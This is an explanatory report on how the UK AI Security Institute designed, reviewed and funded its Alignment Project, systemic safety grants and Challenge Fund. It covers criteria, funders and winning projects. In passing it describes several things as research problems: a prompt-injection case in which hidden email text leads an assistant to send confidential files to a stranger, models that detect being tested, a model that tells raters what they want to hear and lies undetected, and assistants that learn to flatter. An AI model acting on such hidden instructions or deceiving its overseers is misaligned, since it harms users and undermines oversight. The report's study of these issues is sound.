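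The length of the grants was also awkward for theorists. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AISI, 2025) recommended four to six months for projects that AISI funded directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A psychologist could probably test confidence weighting in six months, but a mathematician cannot promise to prove a conjecture by a certain date. She could still promise a research paper, which might contain only a partial proof, because AISI accepted papers as results.

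AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, and it may well have judged proposals that way. But it had already made a choice when it wrote the questions, and that choice affected who would think the call was meant for them.

### How open the call was

AISI invited ideas from outside its list. It said that it was excited about any project that tackled the two challenges, and suggested looking for ideas in other lists, such as those by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic's researchers had described their list, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, as a "tasting menu" and made clear that they were not offering support for work on it. AISI's invitation therefore gave some of those problems a possible source of money. (Some of it might even have been Anthropic's, because the company was one of the outside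 funders that backed the Alignment Project.)

The application rules gave more weight to AISI's own list. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants that the fund's full scope was set out in its research priorities, and that it would "particularly welcome" proposals that matched them. Applications had to pass all five criteria, one of which was relevance. In the expression of interest, the short first-stage application, everyone had to choose the priority area that best fitted their project, and the guidance did not mention an "other" option.

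Suppose a legal scholar hoped to improve how people supervise AI by studying how courts decide whether to trust expert witnesses. AISI accepted non-technical projects that fitted its priorities, so she could apply, and she would probably have chosen cognitive science on the form. She had 500 words to describe the problem, her solution and what was new about it, and to persuade AISI that the topic was relevant. A complexity theorist who picked one of the ten questions about debate had the same limit, but she could use most of the words to describe her method because AISI had already explained why the question mattered.

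The legal scholar's chances also depended on what AISI meant by its priorities. In one part of the guidance, it described the two broad challenges as "priority research questions". Almost any serious idea about alignment would have been relevant if assessors used those challenges as the test, but the legal scholar had a weaker chance if they compared each proposal with the detailed list. The broader reading fits the guidance better, because a proposal could also show its relevance by filling a gap in existing knowledge or giving policymakers useful insights, as well as by advancing the priorities.

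But AISI was not consistent about this. Another criterion was whether a project was actionable. In the guidance document, this meant its results had to be clear, tangible and in line with the research priorities. On AISI's *How to apply* web page, the results only had to contribute to practical applications, policy or safer AI. Applicants who read different versions could reasonably have disagreed about how closely to follow the list.

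At a public webinar on 11 August, a questioner said the two challenges were much broader than the listed areas and asked whether grants would go only to those areas. AISI replied that it was looking for proposals that fit its priorities but was open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety. It said research on data privacy, computer security or new kinds of threat was acceptable if the applicant could connect it to AI safety.

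AISI received more than 800 applications and says it assessed every one for relevance. Applicants had six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September, to submit an expression of interest. AISI hoped to attract people who had never considered alignment before, and a newcomer with six weeks would have found it much easier to adopt one of AISI's questions than to devise and defend a new one. AISI's list of questions therefore probably influenced proposals more than the formal rules did.

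## How were the Alignment Project's 60 grants selected?

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60 projects. If there were exactly 800 applications, about 13% were invited to write full proposals and 59% of those were funded, for an overall success rate of 7.5%.

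Under the published rules, AISI's Research Sponsors reviewed the short first applications and then helped the applicants who passed that stage write stronger full proposals. A separate panel judged the full proposals, and a board made the final decision.

### The first application

A hypothetical psychologist at a Spanish university has read the call's section on cognitive science and wants to test whether a model becomes more honest when its developers give more weight to confident raters. She would have to follow AISI's actual rules.

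She applies through an online portal and starts by confirming that she is eligible. Her university qualifies because it can receive grants from Spain's main research funder. Registered non-profits and companies can apply too, but AISI told companies that instead of a grant they might get venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

The psychologist also needs an employment contract with the university that lasts as long as the grant. PhD students often have no such contract, so they can join a team but usually can't lead one. Researchers with no employer can apply, and AISI may find an organisation to manage the money for them. The project team then checks that each organisation is legally registered and financially sound, and looks for signs of fraud.

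The psychologist next writes an expression of interest. Besides the 500 words on the problem and her solution, she has 500 to say what she will produce and when, and 200 to justify her budget. She also lists her team's five most relevant earlier works. The Sponsors judge the expression of interest on little more than these 1,200 words and the list.

### The five criteria

AISI set out five criteria in its guidance:

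1. Relevance: the project serves the fund's aims, preferably by advancing one of AISI's research priorities.
2. Feasibility: the plan has clear objectives and methods, and the team could carry it out in the time and with the money requested.
3. Innovation: the project is original and goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
4. Actionability: the project will produce something definite, and the team has a plan for getting the results to people who can use them.
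5. Capacity: the team has the skills and track record to do the work, and the budget is reasonable.

The psychologist should do well on relevance because she is answering one of AISI's own questions. She can also promise a set of ratings and a training method that developers could try. She may find it harder to score well on innovation. If other psychologists have already shown that confident people judge pictures more accurately, she has to explain what she would learn by repeating the test with answers from an AI model.

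An application had to pass all five criteria, so a brilliant idea could not make up for a vague plan, although it could have if AISI had added up the scores. Such a rule can reject most of a fairly good field. If an applicant had a two-in-three chance of passing each criterion, and the five results were independent, the chance of passing all five would be (2/3)^5, or about 13%. AISI shortlisted the same share of applicants, but the match is probably a coincidence, since a strong team is likely to do well on several criteria at once and AISI may have kept the shortlist to a size it could manage.

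The rule also disadvantages ambitious ideas, because the more original a project is, the less evidence there is that it will work. An applicant could avoid this problem by proposing a modest first step towards a bold idea, which would also suit a small grant.

AISI wanted newcomers to alignment, but the capacity criterion favoured people already established in another field, which fits the Alignment Team's plan to bring in outside specialists. The psychologist could list her papers on confidence even if she had never worked on AI. A software engineer who wanted to become a researcher would have had more trouble, because AISI said at its webinar that it was less likely to approve people who could not show they had delivered relevant work. The grants did not cover training either, since AISI expected teams to already have the skills they needed.

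It is not clear how strictly AISI applied the five tests. The guidance has no pass mark or scoring scale. At the webinar, AISI said it would evaluate the expressions of interest "holistically" and shortlist those most likely to win funding. That sounds more like an overall judgement than five separate pass-or-fail tests.

### One week to read 800 applications

AISI planned to tell applicants the results a week after the deadline. The 800 applications, at up to 1,200 words each, could total nearly a million words. If 20 Sponsors had shared them equally, each would have read eight a day for five working days. That is possible, but would have left about an hour per application, including any time spent looking at the team's earlier work.

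AISI allowed up to 12 weeks for the same stage of its earlier Challenge Fund. AISI could not have known that so many people would apply to the Alignment Project, and Sponsors could have started on the early applications before the deadline. AISI does not seem to have said whether it kept to the one-week timetable.

AISI does not seem to have named the Sponsors either. Most were probably its own researchers. On the home page of *The Alignment Project*, AISI offers grantees support from its Alignment Team, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised mentorship from "AISI's own leading scientists". The application guidance also mentions a wider network of experts, so some Sponsors may have come from outside.

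It matters who the Sponsors were because they had so much influence over who was rejected. About 740 applicants failed, roughly 700 of them (94%) at the first stage. A few of those may have been ineligible and never reached a Sponsor, but the independent panel could have rejected at most 41 applicants.

A full proposal took about a month to prepare, so rejecting most applicants on a short first form saved about 700 teams from writing proposals that would have failed. It also let AISI spend its time on the applications with the best chance.

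AISI did not give individual feedback to the applicants it rejected. A cryptographer trying alignment for the first time, for example, would not have known whether AISI thought her topic was irrelevant, her plan unrealistic or her budget too high. She could revise her application for a later round, but AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. This was a missed opportunity for a fund that hoped to bring new people into the field. Even one sentence naming the criterion an applicant had failed would have helped, although AISI may not have had time to write 700 of them.

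### Rewriting the proposal with a Sponsor

If the psychologist is one of the 101, AISI assigns her a Sponsor who knows her subject. They have about four weeks to turn her short application into a full proposal with a detailed budget. The Sponsor can comment on the aims, methods, risks and costs, and checks the proposal a final time before she submits it.

For example, the Sponsor might tell her that 50 raters are too few to detect a modest effect. He might also suggest training two copies of the same model, one with the weighted ratings and one without, so that she can attribute any difference to the weighting. According to the UK AI Security Institute, shortlisted applicants also worked on their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI.

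This help probably benefits newcomers most. Experienced alignment researchers already know what AISI is looking for and which experiments others have tried. A psychologist new to the field may not know that a model can easily cheat her measure of honesty. If AISI had judged only the first drafts, it would have favoured people who already knew the field.

The drawback is that an applicant has little reason to refuse advice from someone who works with her funder. She will probably adopt the method her Sponsor prefers, even if she had a good reason for choosing another. AISI also let each applicant and Sponsor decide how often to meet, so some applicants may have had much more help than others. The panel would then have been comparing the Sponsors' work as well as the applicants'.

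### The panel, the board and the funders

AISI kept each applicant's Sponsor off the final panel to prevent "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to succeed. AISI also barred Sponsors from telling applicants the result.

AISI worded this rule in two ways. In its answers to applicants' questions, it described the panel as independent of "the Research Sponsors", which suggests that no Sponsor could sit on it. In the application guidance, it described the panel as independent only of "assigned" Sponsors, which would let the psychologist's Sponsor judge a rival's proposal, though not hers.

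The panel made recommendations, and a Selection Board Panel was supposed to make the final decision. When AISI announced the grants, it referred instead to expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which may have been the Selection Board Panel under another name. Moderation usually means comparing reviewers' marks so that no applicant loses out because of a harsh marker. AISI does not seem to have named the members of either body.

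Coalition funders, the outside bodies that back the project, could also score the proposals. AISI told applicants that each funder might use its own criteria, but didn't say what would happen if a funder disliked a proposal that the panel had recommended. Presumably the funder could refuse to pay for it, and AISI could look for the money elsewhere. Applicants could not prepare for the funders' criteria because the guidance covered only AISI's.

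AISI planned to tell applicants the results between 5 and 19 November 2025, but the government did not announce the grants until 20 February 2026. The decisions may still have been made on schedule, because the government timed its announcement for the last day of an international AI summit in India. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, had already announced its grant on 10 February.

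After the award, grantees typically have a monthly call with their Sponsor, and AISI pays them monthly in arrears if they report progress against agreed milestones. So the psychologist's university has to pay her research assistants first and claim the money back. A large university can do that easily, but a small charity might struggle, and AISI pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If a team can't finish its project, AISI may end the grant or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has a good reason.

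### Where the money came from

The fund opened with £15 million, which was a lot for this field. At the exchange rate OpenAI later used for its own contribution, that was about $20 million. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such research, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

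By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, and six more backers had joined.

| Type of backer | July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
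| Philanthropic funders and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the sum as $7.5 million and says Renaissance Philanthropy was helping to administer it. The announcements do not break down the rest of the new money.

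In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, as well as venture capital for companies. It is unclear whether the £15 million or the £27 million included any of this support. If either did, the cash available for salaries and experiments was less than the stated total.

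Official pages also differ on whether £27 million is the amount AISI raised or the amount it awarded. In February, AISI and the government both described it as money available for research, and OpenAI gave it as the size of the fund. But the project's home page later listed "over £27 million" as the amount AISI had awarded to "over 60 projects" in its first round.

The February version is safer, because AISI and its partners had certainly raised or pledged £27 million by then. They may have awarded all of it by the time someone updated the home page, or whoever updated the page may have confused the size of the fund with the value of the grants. The arithmetic doesn't settle which, because an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects would fit within the normal range of £50,000 to £1 million, but so would a much lower average.

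The extra money probably helped many of the shortlisted applicants. OpenAI said that its grant had not influenced the selection process and would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. So AISI evidently had good proposals that it could not yet afford. If the average grant was £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects, about a third of the shortlist. This estimate is rough, since AISI could have offered smaller grants, but it suggests that the 59% success rate at the second stage depended on fundraising as well as on the quality of the proposals.

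### What AISI funded

AISI wrote that the 60 projects covered mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement did not include a count for each field or type of organisation. AISI published a list of the winners, and either AISI or the winners' institutions have described at least seven of the projects.

| Project | Researchers | Closest part of the call |
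|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a non-profit founded by one of the project's expert advisers | "Moonshots" |
| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Economic theory and game theory |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Alex Smolin (Toulouse) and Piotr Dworczak (Northwestern) | Economic theory and game theory |
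| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Learning theory |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | Learning theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | Learning theory or cognitive science |
| Models' awareness of being tested | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute) | Benchmark design and evaluation |

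The last column is an estimate from the projects' descriptions, and AISI may have classified them differently. The seven projects are also not a random sample. AISI chose three to show the range of the portfolio, and the other four are easy to find because a university or institute publicised them. None of the seven is mainly about debate, the method AISI had written about most. But even if 12 of the 60 grants had gone to debate research, a random sample of seven would have about a one-in-five chance of including none of them.

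At least three of the 60 grants went to Stanford, one of 466 institutions that applied. AISI announced one of the three, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists the other two. Some of the money therefore went to researchers who already had prestigious posts, but this is not evidence of favouritism, because Stanford is unusually strong in AI and AISI did not limit the number of applications from one organisation.

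Applicants came from 42 countries, but according to the UK government the winners came from only eight. Some narrowing was inevitable. With a success rate of 7.5%, a country would need about nine applications to have an even chance of winning at least one grant. If the 800 applications had been spread evenly across the 42 countries, around 32 countries could have expected a grant. A few countries probably sent most of the applications, but without a count for each country, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference this explains.

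The winning projects address some of the problems in the call. Van Roy plans to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous AI system. His project with Duchi and Johari is about what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes the other economics project only by its title, which mentions misalignment, robustness and trust.

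The German team is studying how models detect when they are being tested, a concern AISI had raised in its main agenda. The ELLIS Institute said the research would advance six of the Alignment Project's priority areas, including training dynamics and access to models' internal mechanisms. The team plans to release its measurements and methods for others to use. Its grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, much longer than the four to six months AISI had recommended for projects it funded directly.

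### An economics project: rules for AI systems

Bergemann and Morris study mechanism design, in which economists start with the result they want and work out which rules would produce it. In an auction, for example, the seller doesn't know how much each bidder thinks the item is worth. If the highest bidder has to pay her own bid, she will probably offer less than she thinks the item is worth. If she has to pay only the second-highest bid, her best strategy is to bid the full amount she thinks it is worth.

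People who supervise AI have a similar problem, because they may not know what a system can do or what it is trying to achieve. Bergemann and Morris want to design rules for AI systems already in use that balance safety against usefulness. Part of the project is about how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. For instance, an assistant that learns what a user likes becomes more helpful, but it may also learn to flatter them.

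The other part is about what the researchers call "memory design". A restaurant owner who has just passed a hygiene inspection may become careless because she knows the inspector won't be back for months. Developers could make an AI system forget each inspection, so that it had no record of when the last one took place. Economists have had little reason to study this because it has no real equivalent for people.

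The main difficulty with the approach is that incentives work only if the designer knows roughly what the other side wants. Auction theorists can assume that bidders prefer to keep their money, but it is much less clear what an AI system prefers, or whether its preferences are stable enough to design rules around. AISI raised a related problem in the call when it asked how economists should model systems with limited reasoning ability.

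Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh have also written a working paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, about how to govern an agent whose abilities and aims are partly hidden. According to Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*, the paper spread widely on social media, which is unusual in this branch of economics. Its title is similar to the grant's, but the grant may not have funded it.

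### A physics project: more predictable training

Silverstein and Ganguli are trying to make the training of AI models easier to predict. Developers train a model with an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The process is a bit like a ball rolling through a landscape in which height represents error. In most methods, something like friction slows the ball until it settles in a valley. There are many valleys, and it is hard to predict which one the ball will settle in. Models from two equally deep valleys may behave differently after release.

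Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball has no friction and so keeps moving instead of settling. Physicists have long studied systems like this. Under certain conditions, they can calculate how much time the ball will spend in each part of the landscape, which gives the probability of finding it there but not its exact position at a given moment.

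The grant funds a test of the method at a meaningful scale. The researchers will also change the attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, to see whether this makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the method could be useful to companies with no particular interest in alignment. That would help it spread, but it could also speed up the development of more capable models.

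The researchers then want to find out whether they can use the probabilities to steer training towards aligned models, even when a misaligned one would be simpler. Suppose one model has learned to be honest and another has learned to say whatever its raters want to hear. If the raters never catch the second model lying, both may have the same error during training. The researchers might be able to use Energy Conserving Descent to estimate how likely they are to get a model from each part of the landscape, but they would still need another way to tell which parts contain the honest ones.

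## How do the systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund differ?

AISI opened two smaller grant schemes before the Alignment Project. The systemic safety grants paid for research on the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, courts and phone networks, and outside reviewers rejected most of the unsuccessful applicants. The Challenge Fund focused mostly on making AI systems themselves safer, and AISI seems to have judged the applications without outside reviewers.

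### What the systemic safety grants were for

The government announced the systemic safety grants at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), AISI had so far concentrated on AI models and now wanted to study the systems and infrastructure around them before more advanced models arrived. It planned to award about 20 small exploratory grants and then invite bids for larger projects.

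Applications opened on 15 October 2024. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase had £4 million of the £8.5 million budget, enough for 20 grants at the £200,000 maximum.

AISI ruled out research on the models themselves. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) illustrates the rule with misinformation. Researchers could not apply for funding to train a model to make fewer factual errors, but they could apply for funding to help people trust legitimate articles even when AI models were unreliable.

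Within that limit, the call was broad. AISI suggested five general themes and ten sectors, from education to emergency services, and welcomed others. An economist could study how insurers should price the risk of a rare AI disaster, for example, or an engineer could work out what a water company should do if the AI system it relied on suddenly stopped working. AISI was mainly interested in problems that might arise within two to five years.

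In the AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, AISI gave three goals for the first phase:

1. Gain an initial understanding of the risks of using advanced AI in important sectors.
2. Build a wider community of researchers who study these risks.
3. Identify promising ways to reduce the risks, which later phases could promote.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) did not yet know which problems mattered most when it offered its systemic safety grants, as it acknowledged in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers to applicants' questions. It wanted to "crowdsource ideas" about what AI might do to society, how to measure the risks and which ones to tackle first. It also hoped to find research groups it had overlooked or underestimated. For the Alignment Project, by contrast, AISI wrote most of the questions itself and looked for people to answer them.

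On its grants page, the AI Security Institute later described the aims more ambitiously. They included "models and methodologies that ensure AI systems operate safely and predictably at scale", which is a lot to expect from 20 seed grants.

### Who chose the projects

AISI ran the scheme with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which mainly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which mainly funds businesses. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). They organised the peer review and administered the grants, while AISI made the final decision.

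UKRI sought reviewers through a survey open to anyone interested, including people from companies and charities. According to UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), each reviewer would need about three hours between 28 November and 5 December. All assessors at this stage had to come from outside both UKRI and AISI.

The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that more than 150 reviewers read over 300 applications and shortlisted 82. If each reviewer spent three hours, each application got about 90 minutes in total, or half an hour from each of three people. That is not long, but the Alignment Project's Sponsors probably had less time for each application, and an applicant there may have depended on one person's opinion.

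AISI had warned applicants that it might use "partial randomisation" to draw up the shortlist. Reviewers can usually agree on the best and worst proposals, but they often disagree about those in the middle. A funder can therefore shortlist the best, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest for the remaining places. This saves reviewers from arguing over small differences, and within the draw, an unusual proposal from an unknown university has the same chance as a conventional one from a famous laboratory. AISI does not seem to have said whether it drew lots.

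An expert panel then assessed the 82 shortlisted applications. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired it. AISI made the final selection from the panel's recommendations, "in line with the programme's objectives".

So AISI's influence was greatest at the beginning and the end. Roughly 220 of the 280 or so unsuccessful applicants were rejected at the stage run by UKRI, so AISI had at most 82 projects to choose from. But it could still have shaped the final list. Suppose the panel's top-ranked projects included four on hospitals and none on transport. AISI could have replaced the fourth hospital project with a slightly weaker one on self-driving cars, because it wanted to learn about several sectors. It does not seem to have published the panel's ranking, so outsiders can't tell how often it made such swaps, if at all.

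### The 20 projects

AISI announced the winners in 2025. The table groups them by the subject in their titles, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI agents | Agents that operate computers (Oxford); agents in competitive and cooperative games (Edinburgh); cooperation between agents in telecoms (Leeds); cooperation in groups of agents (King's College London) |
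| Particular industries and professions | AI in clinics (Newton's Tree, a company); judges' use of AI agents (Ulster); investment (Edinburgh); computer-generated data for self-driving cars (Coventry); high-hazard workplaces (Health and Safety Executive and Emlyn Square) |
| Work and public services | Skills for working with AI-controlled machinery (King's College London and two companies); workers' role in AI safety (Queen Mary University of London); AI in the public sector (Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin) |
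| Information | Disinformation during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute); agents that check information (Oxford, McGill and Mila) |
| Privacy and security | Working out where a photograph was taken (Southampton, University College London and Queensland); AI in wearable devices (Glasgow and Edinburgh); confidential use of AI models (Imperial) |
| General methods | Learning from AI incidents (Nottingham); resilience and accountability (East Anglia and Sussex); hard choices (Oxford) |

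Carl Macrae's project at Nottingham is about how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Aviation has done this for decades. When a plane crashes, investigators publish the cause, and other airlines can check their planes for the same fault. AI has no system as well established as this. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the hospital may fix the problem quietly, and another hospital with the same chatbot may not hear about it until one of its own patients is harmed.

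The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is studying how AI-made disinformation could lead to public disorder after a security incident. In the hours after an attack, a convincing fake video could spread widely before the police are able to say who did it. This is a good example of a systemic project because it could help the police and broadcasters prepare for such videos even if nobody could stop models from making them.

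(The institute was also one of the bodies AISI planned to work with when it announced the scheme in May 2024. By October, AISI listed only the research council and Innovate UK as its delivery partners, so the institute probably had no part in the selection.)

Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford are studying how AI systems should make hard choices. Chang is a philosopher known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two careers were equally good, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer should settle it. But most people would still be undecided, which suggests the careers were not equal. Many AI systems give each option a score, so they treat one as better unless the scores are identical. A system that could recognise parity might instead leave the decision to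 a person.

The Oxford project does not seem to fit AISI's rule against work on models. AISI described it as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory", which sounds much more like a change to the AI system than to the society around it. The reviewers may have seen a connection that is not obvious from the title, or AISI may have cared more about funding a good idea than about enforcing the rule.

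The projects covered a broad range of sectors, including health, finance, law, transport and communications, all of which AISI had given as examples. Their topics were less varied, as six of the 20 titles mention AI agents. No title mentions insurance, which AISI had suggested twice, or food and water, but this may only be because few people applied to study them.

The winners were also more varied in type than the published Alignment Project winners. They included a company and a government regulator, although 17 of the 20 projects involved at least one university. They were less international because the rules required each project to have a leader based in the UK. Foreign partners could join a project but receive at most 30% of its money.

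### The second phase

AISI told applicants that one of the main tests of the first phase would be whether it identified promising directions for larger grants in the second. UKRI promised reviewers "future rounds with more substantial awards", and the government still had £4.5 million of the £8.5 million to spend.

AISI does not seem to have opened a second phase. The 20 projects were due to last about a year, so they could have finished by mid-2026 and given AISI results to build on. AISI did not present the Challenge Fund as the second phase, and the fund opened in March 2025, too early to draw on results from the first. But the fund also covered some research on society, and AISI may have decided that this was enough.

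A seed grant is mainly a way to find out what deserves more money. Macrae could use £200,000 to design a process for investigating AI incidents and perhaps try it out in a few organisations, but a national system would need staff for many years. Without a second phase, he would have to persuade another funder that the problem was worth solving, even though AISI had already decided it was.

### The Challenge Fund

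AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 with £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 grants of between £50,000 and £200,000. Unlike the systemic safety grants, the fund was open to teams led from abroad but not to companies.

The fund had four priority areas, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience.

The first three areas match AISI's three solutions teams. A few days later, those teams described the work they wanted to see. For example, AISI was worried about attackers who hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Someone might put invisible text in an email, and a company's AI assistant might follow it and send confidential files to a stranger. A computer scientist could apply for a grant to find out how often this works and how to stop it.

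The fourth area, making systems and infrastructure more resilient to problems caused by AI, was close to the subject of the systemic safety grants. AISI also considered ideas outside the four areas.

AISI opened the Challenge Fund before it had published its research agenda. About three months later, it announced in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that it had revised the fund's priority areas to bring them closer to the agenda. By then it had received more than a hundred applications written for the old priority areas. Applicants it had rejected could apply again, which helped, but a small team might already have spent weeks on a proposal for a topic to which AISI now gave lower priority.

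### How applications worked

The Challenge Fund originally had no single deadline. AISI promised to assess each expression of interest within 12 weeks of receiving it. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four to six weeks improving their proposals with a Research Sponsor, and AISI had another 12 weeks to decide.

A rolling scheme lets researchers apply when their idea is ready, but the funder has to judge each application without knowing what will arrive later. AISI could run out of money before the best proposals came in if it accepted too many early ones, or have money left over at the end if it was too strict.

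The government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, or by the end of May. This was unrealistic, because on AISI's own timetable someone who applied on the first day might not have had a final answer until mid-September or October. Whoever wrote the announcement probably mistook the first stage's time limit for the length of the whole process.

AISI also planned to pay grantees only after they had finished the research and AISI had approved their final report, so a non-profit with a £200,000 grant would have had to cover the whole sum from other sources until then. After applicants complained about this and other problems, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, which it later used for the Alignment Project too.

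UK AISI eventually set a closing date of 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. Two days earlier, it had opened the much larger Alignment Project. In the project's guidance, it encouraged applications from people who had applied unsuccessfully to either of the earlier schemes.

### Would the research have happened anyway?

AISI wanted the Challenge Fund to pay only for research that would not happen otherwise, but this is difficult to check. Applicants know much more than AISI about their other sources of money, and they have a reason to say that nobody else will pay. The requirement can also favour weaker proposals, because a team that several other funders have rejected, perhaps rightly, can easily show that it needs AISI's money, while a team with an excellent idea could probably get money elsewhere and so might not qualify.

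Many cases fall in between. Suppose a professor could study hidden instructions in emails with her existing budget, but only after another project ends in two years. The research would happen without the grant, but the grant would bring the results forward by two years, which could be very valuable in a field that changes this quickly. AISI presumably had to use its judgement in such cases. The government described the test less strictly than AISI did, as a reason to give a project priority.

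### What the Challenge Fund paid for

AISI does not seem to have published a list of Challenge Fund winners or said how many there were. Slow decisions can't explain this, because on AISI's timetable even last-day applicants should have had an answer by the end of February 2026. The fund's entry on Contracts Finder lists no awards either, and gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contract, which is presumably a placeholder.

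AISI may have made many grants without publicising them. Researchers normally name their funders when they publish, so a search of the acknowledgements in recent papers could identify some of the winners. But it would miss projects that failed or have not published yet. AISI may also have good reasons to keep some security research quiet, though these would hardly apply to a whole scheme open to applicants from around the world.

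Without a list, nobody outside AISI can tell whether it spent the £5 million, whether any of the money went to societal resilience, or whether AISI funded the unusual ideas it invited.

### Scope, review and decisions

| | Systemic safety grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the scope | AISI, with contributions from UKRI and advice from outside researchers | AISI, which later revised it to fit its research agenda |
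| How broad it was | Almost any part of society, but no work on the models themselves | Four areas, three of them about AI systems themselves, plus other relevant topics |
| Who reviewed | More than 150 outside reviewers, then an expert panel | Apparently AISI, which mentioned no outside reviewers on its grants page |
| Who decided | AISI | AISI |

AISI wrote the scope and made the final choice in both schemes, so UKRI's involvement only partly separated those two jobs. Still, applicants for systemic safety grants had to convince people outside AISI, while Challenge Fund applicants may have had to convince only AISI. AISI's summary on the government's grants portal, *AISI Challenge Fund*, doesn't mention any reviewers, though the fund's application pack may have said more about them.

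The difference makes some sense, because AISI's specialists know far more about safeguards, control and alignment than about courts or phone networks. But the Challenge Fund's fourth area, societal resilience, covered many of the same topics as the systemic safety grants. If AISI did judge those proposals alone, it gave up the outside knowledge it had needed a few months earlier.

Each successive scheme also left less room for research on society. It was the whole subject of the systemic safety grants and one of four areas in the Challenge Fund, but it was not one of the Alignment Project's two challenges. Meanwhile, the money grew from £4 million in the first phase of the systemic grants to £27 million for the Alignment Project. AISI's suggestion that rejected applicants try the Alignment Project was therefore much less useful to those who wanted to study society. An applicant with a plan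 for testing whether a model is honest could submit much the same proposal, but one who wanted to study how hospitals would cope if their AI systems failed would have had to turn the study into a project about alignment or control.

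## How are outside experts consulted, and what can they decide?

Outside experts can help write a grant scheme's research questions, advise on its general direction, review proposals, or decide who gets the money. These roles carry very different amounts of power. A reviewer who rejects an application decides its outcome, while an adviser may never learn whether anyone acted on her advice.

| Role | Outsiders who had it in AISI's schemes | What they could decide |
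|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Staff of Redwood Research (the Alignment Project's list on AI control); UKRI (part of the systemic safety call) | Some of the content, though AISI chose what to publish |
| Advising on direction | The Alignment Project's seven expert advisers | Nothing, under their published remit |
| Reviewing proposals | More than 150 reviewers and an expert panel (systemic safety grants); any coalition funder that wished to (Alignment Project) | Which systemic safety applications AISI could choose from; scores and recommendations elsewhere |
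| Deciding awards | Nobody whom AISI has named | Unknown |

AISI's best-known outside experts seem to have the least formal power. The systemic safety grant reviewers, who volunteered through an open survey, rejected about 220 applicants. The seven advisers include two winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, but AISI has published nothing that gives them a vote.

### Outsiders who wrote part of the call

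The clearest example of outside authorship is the Alignment Project's list of questions on AI control. Five people signed the version that Julian Stastny and colleagues posted on a forum, and two of them, Stastny and Buck Shlegeris, work at Redwood Research.

It made sense to consult outside specialists because few organisations specialise in AI control, and people who work on a problem every day know which experiments others have already tried. But whoever wrote the research questions also influenced every later stage, because applicants had to say which priority area they were applying under. If the writers overlooked a problem, few people would have proposed to work on it, and even a fair panel would have had few or no proposals on it to choose from.

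Redwood could also benefit without applying for a grant. If ten university groups study control as Redwood describes it, they will cite Redwood's papers and train students whom Redwood might hire. Anyone who writes a research agenda, including AISI, can benefit in this way, and it does harm only if the approach is wrong or crowds out a better one.

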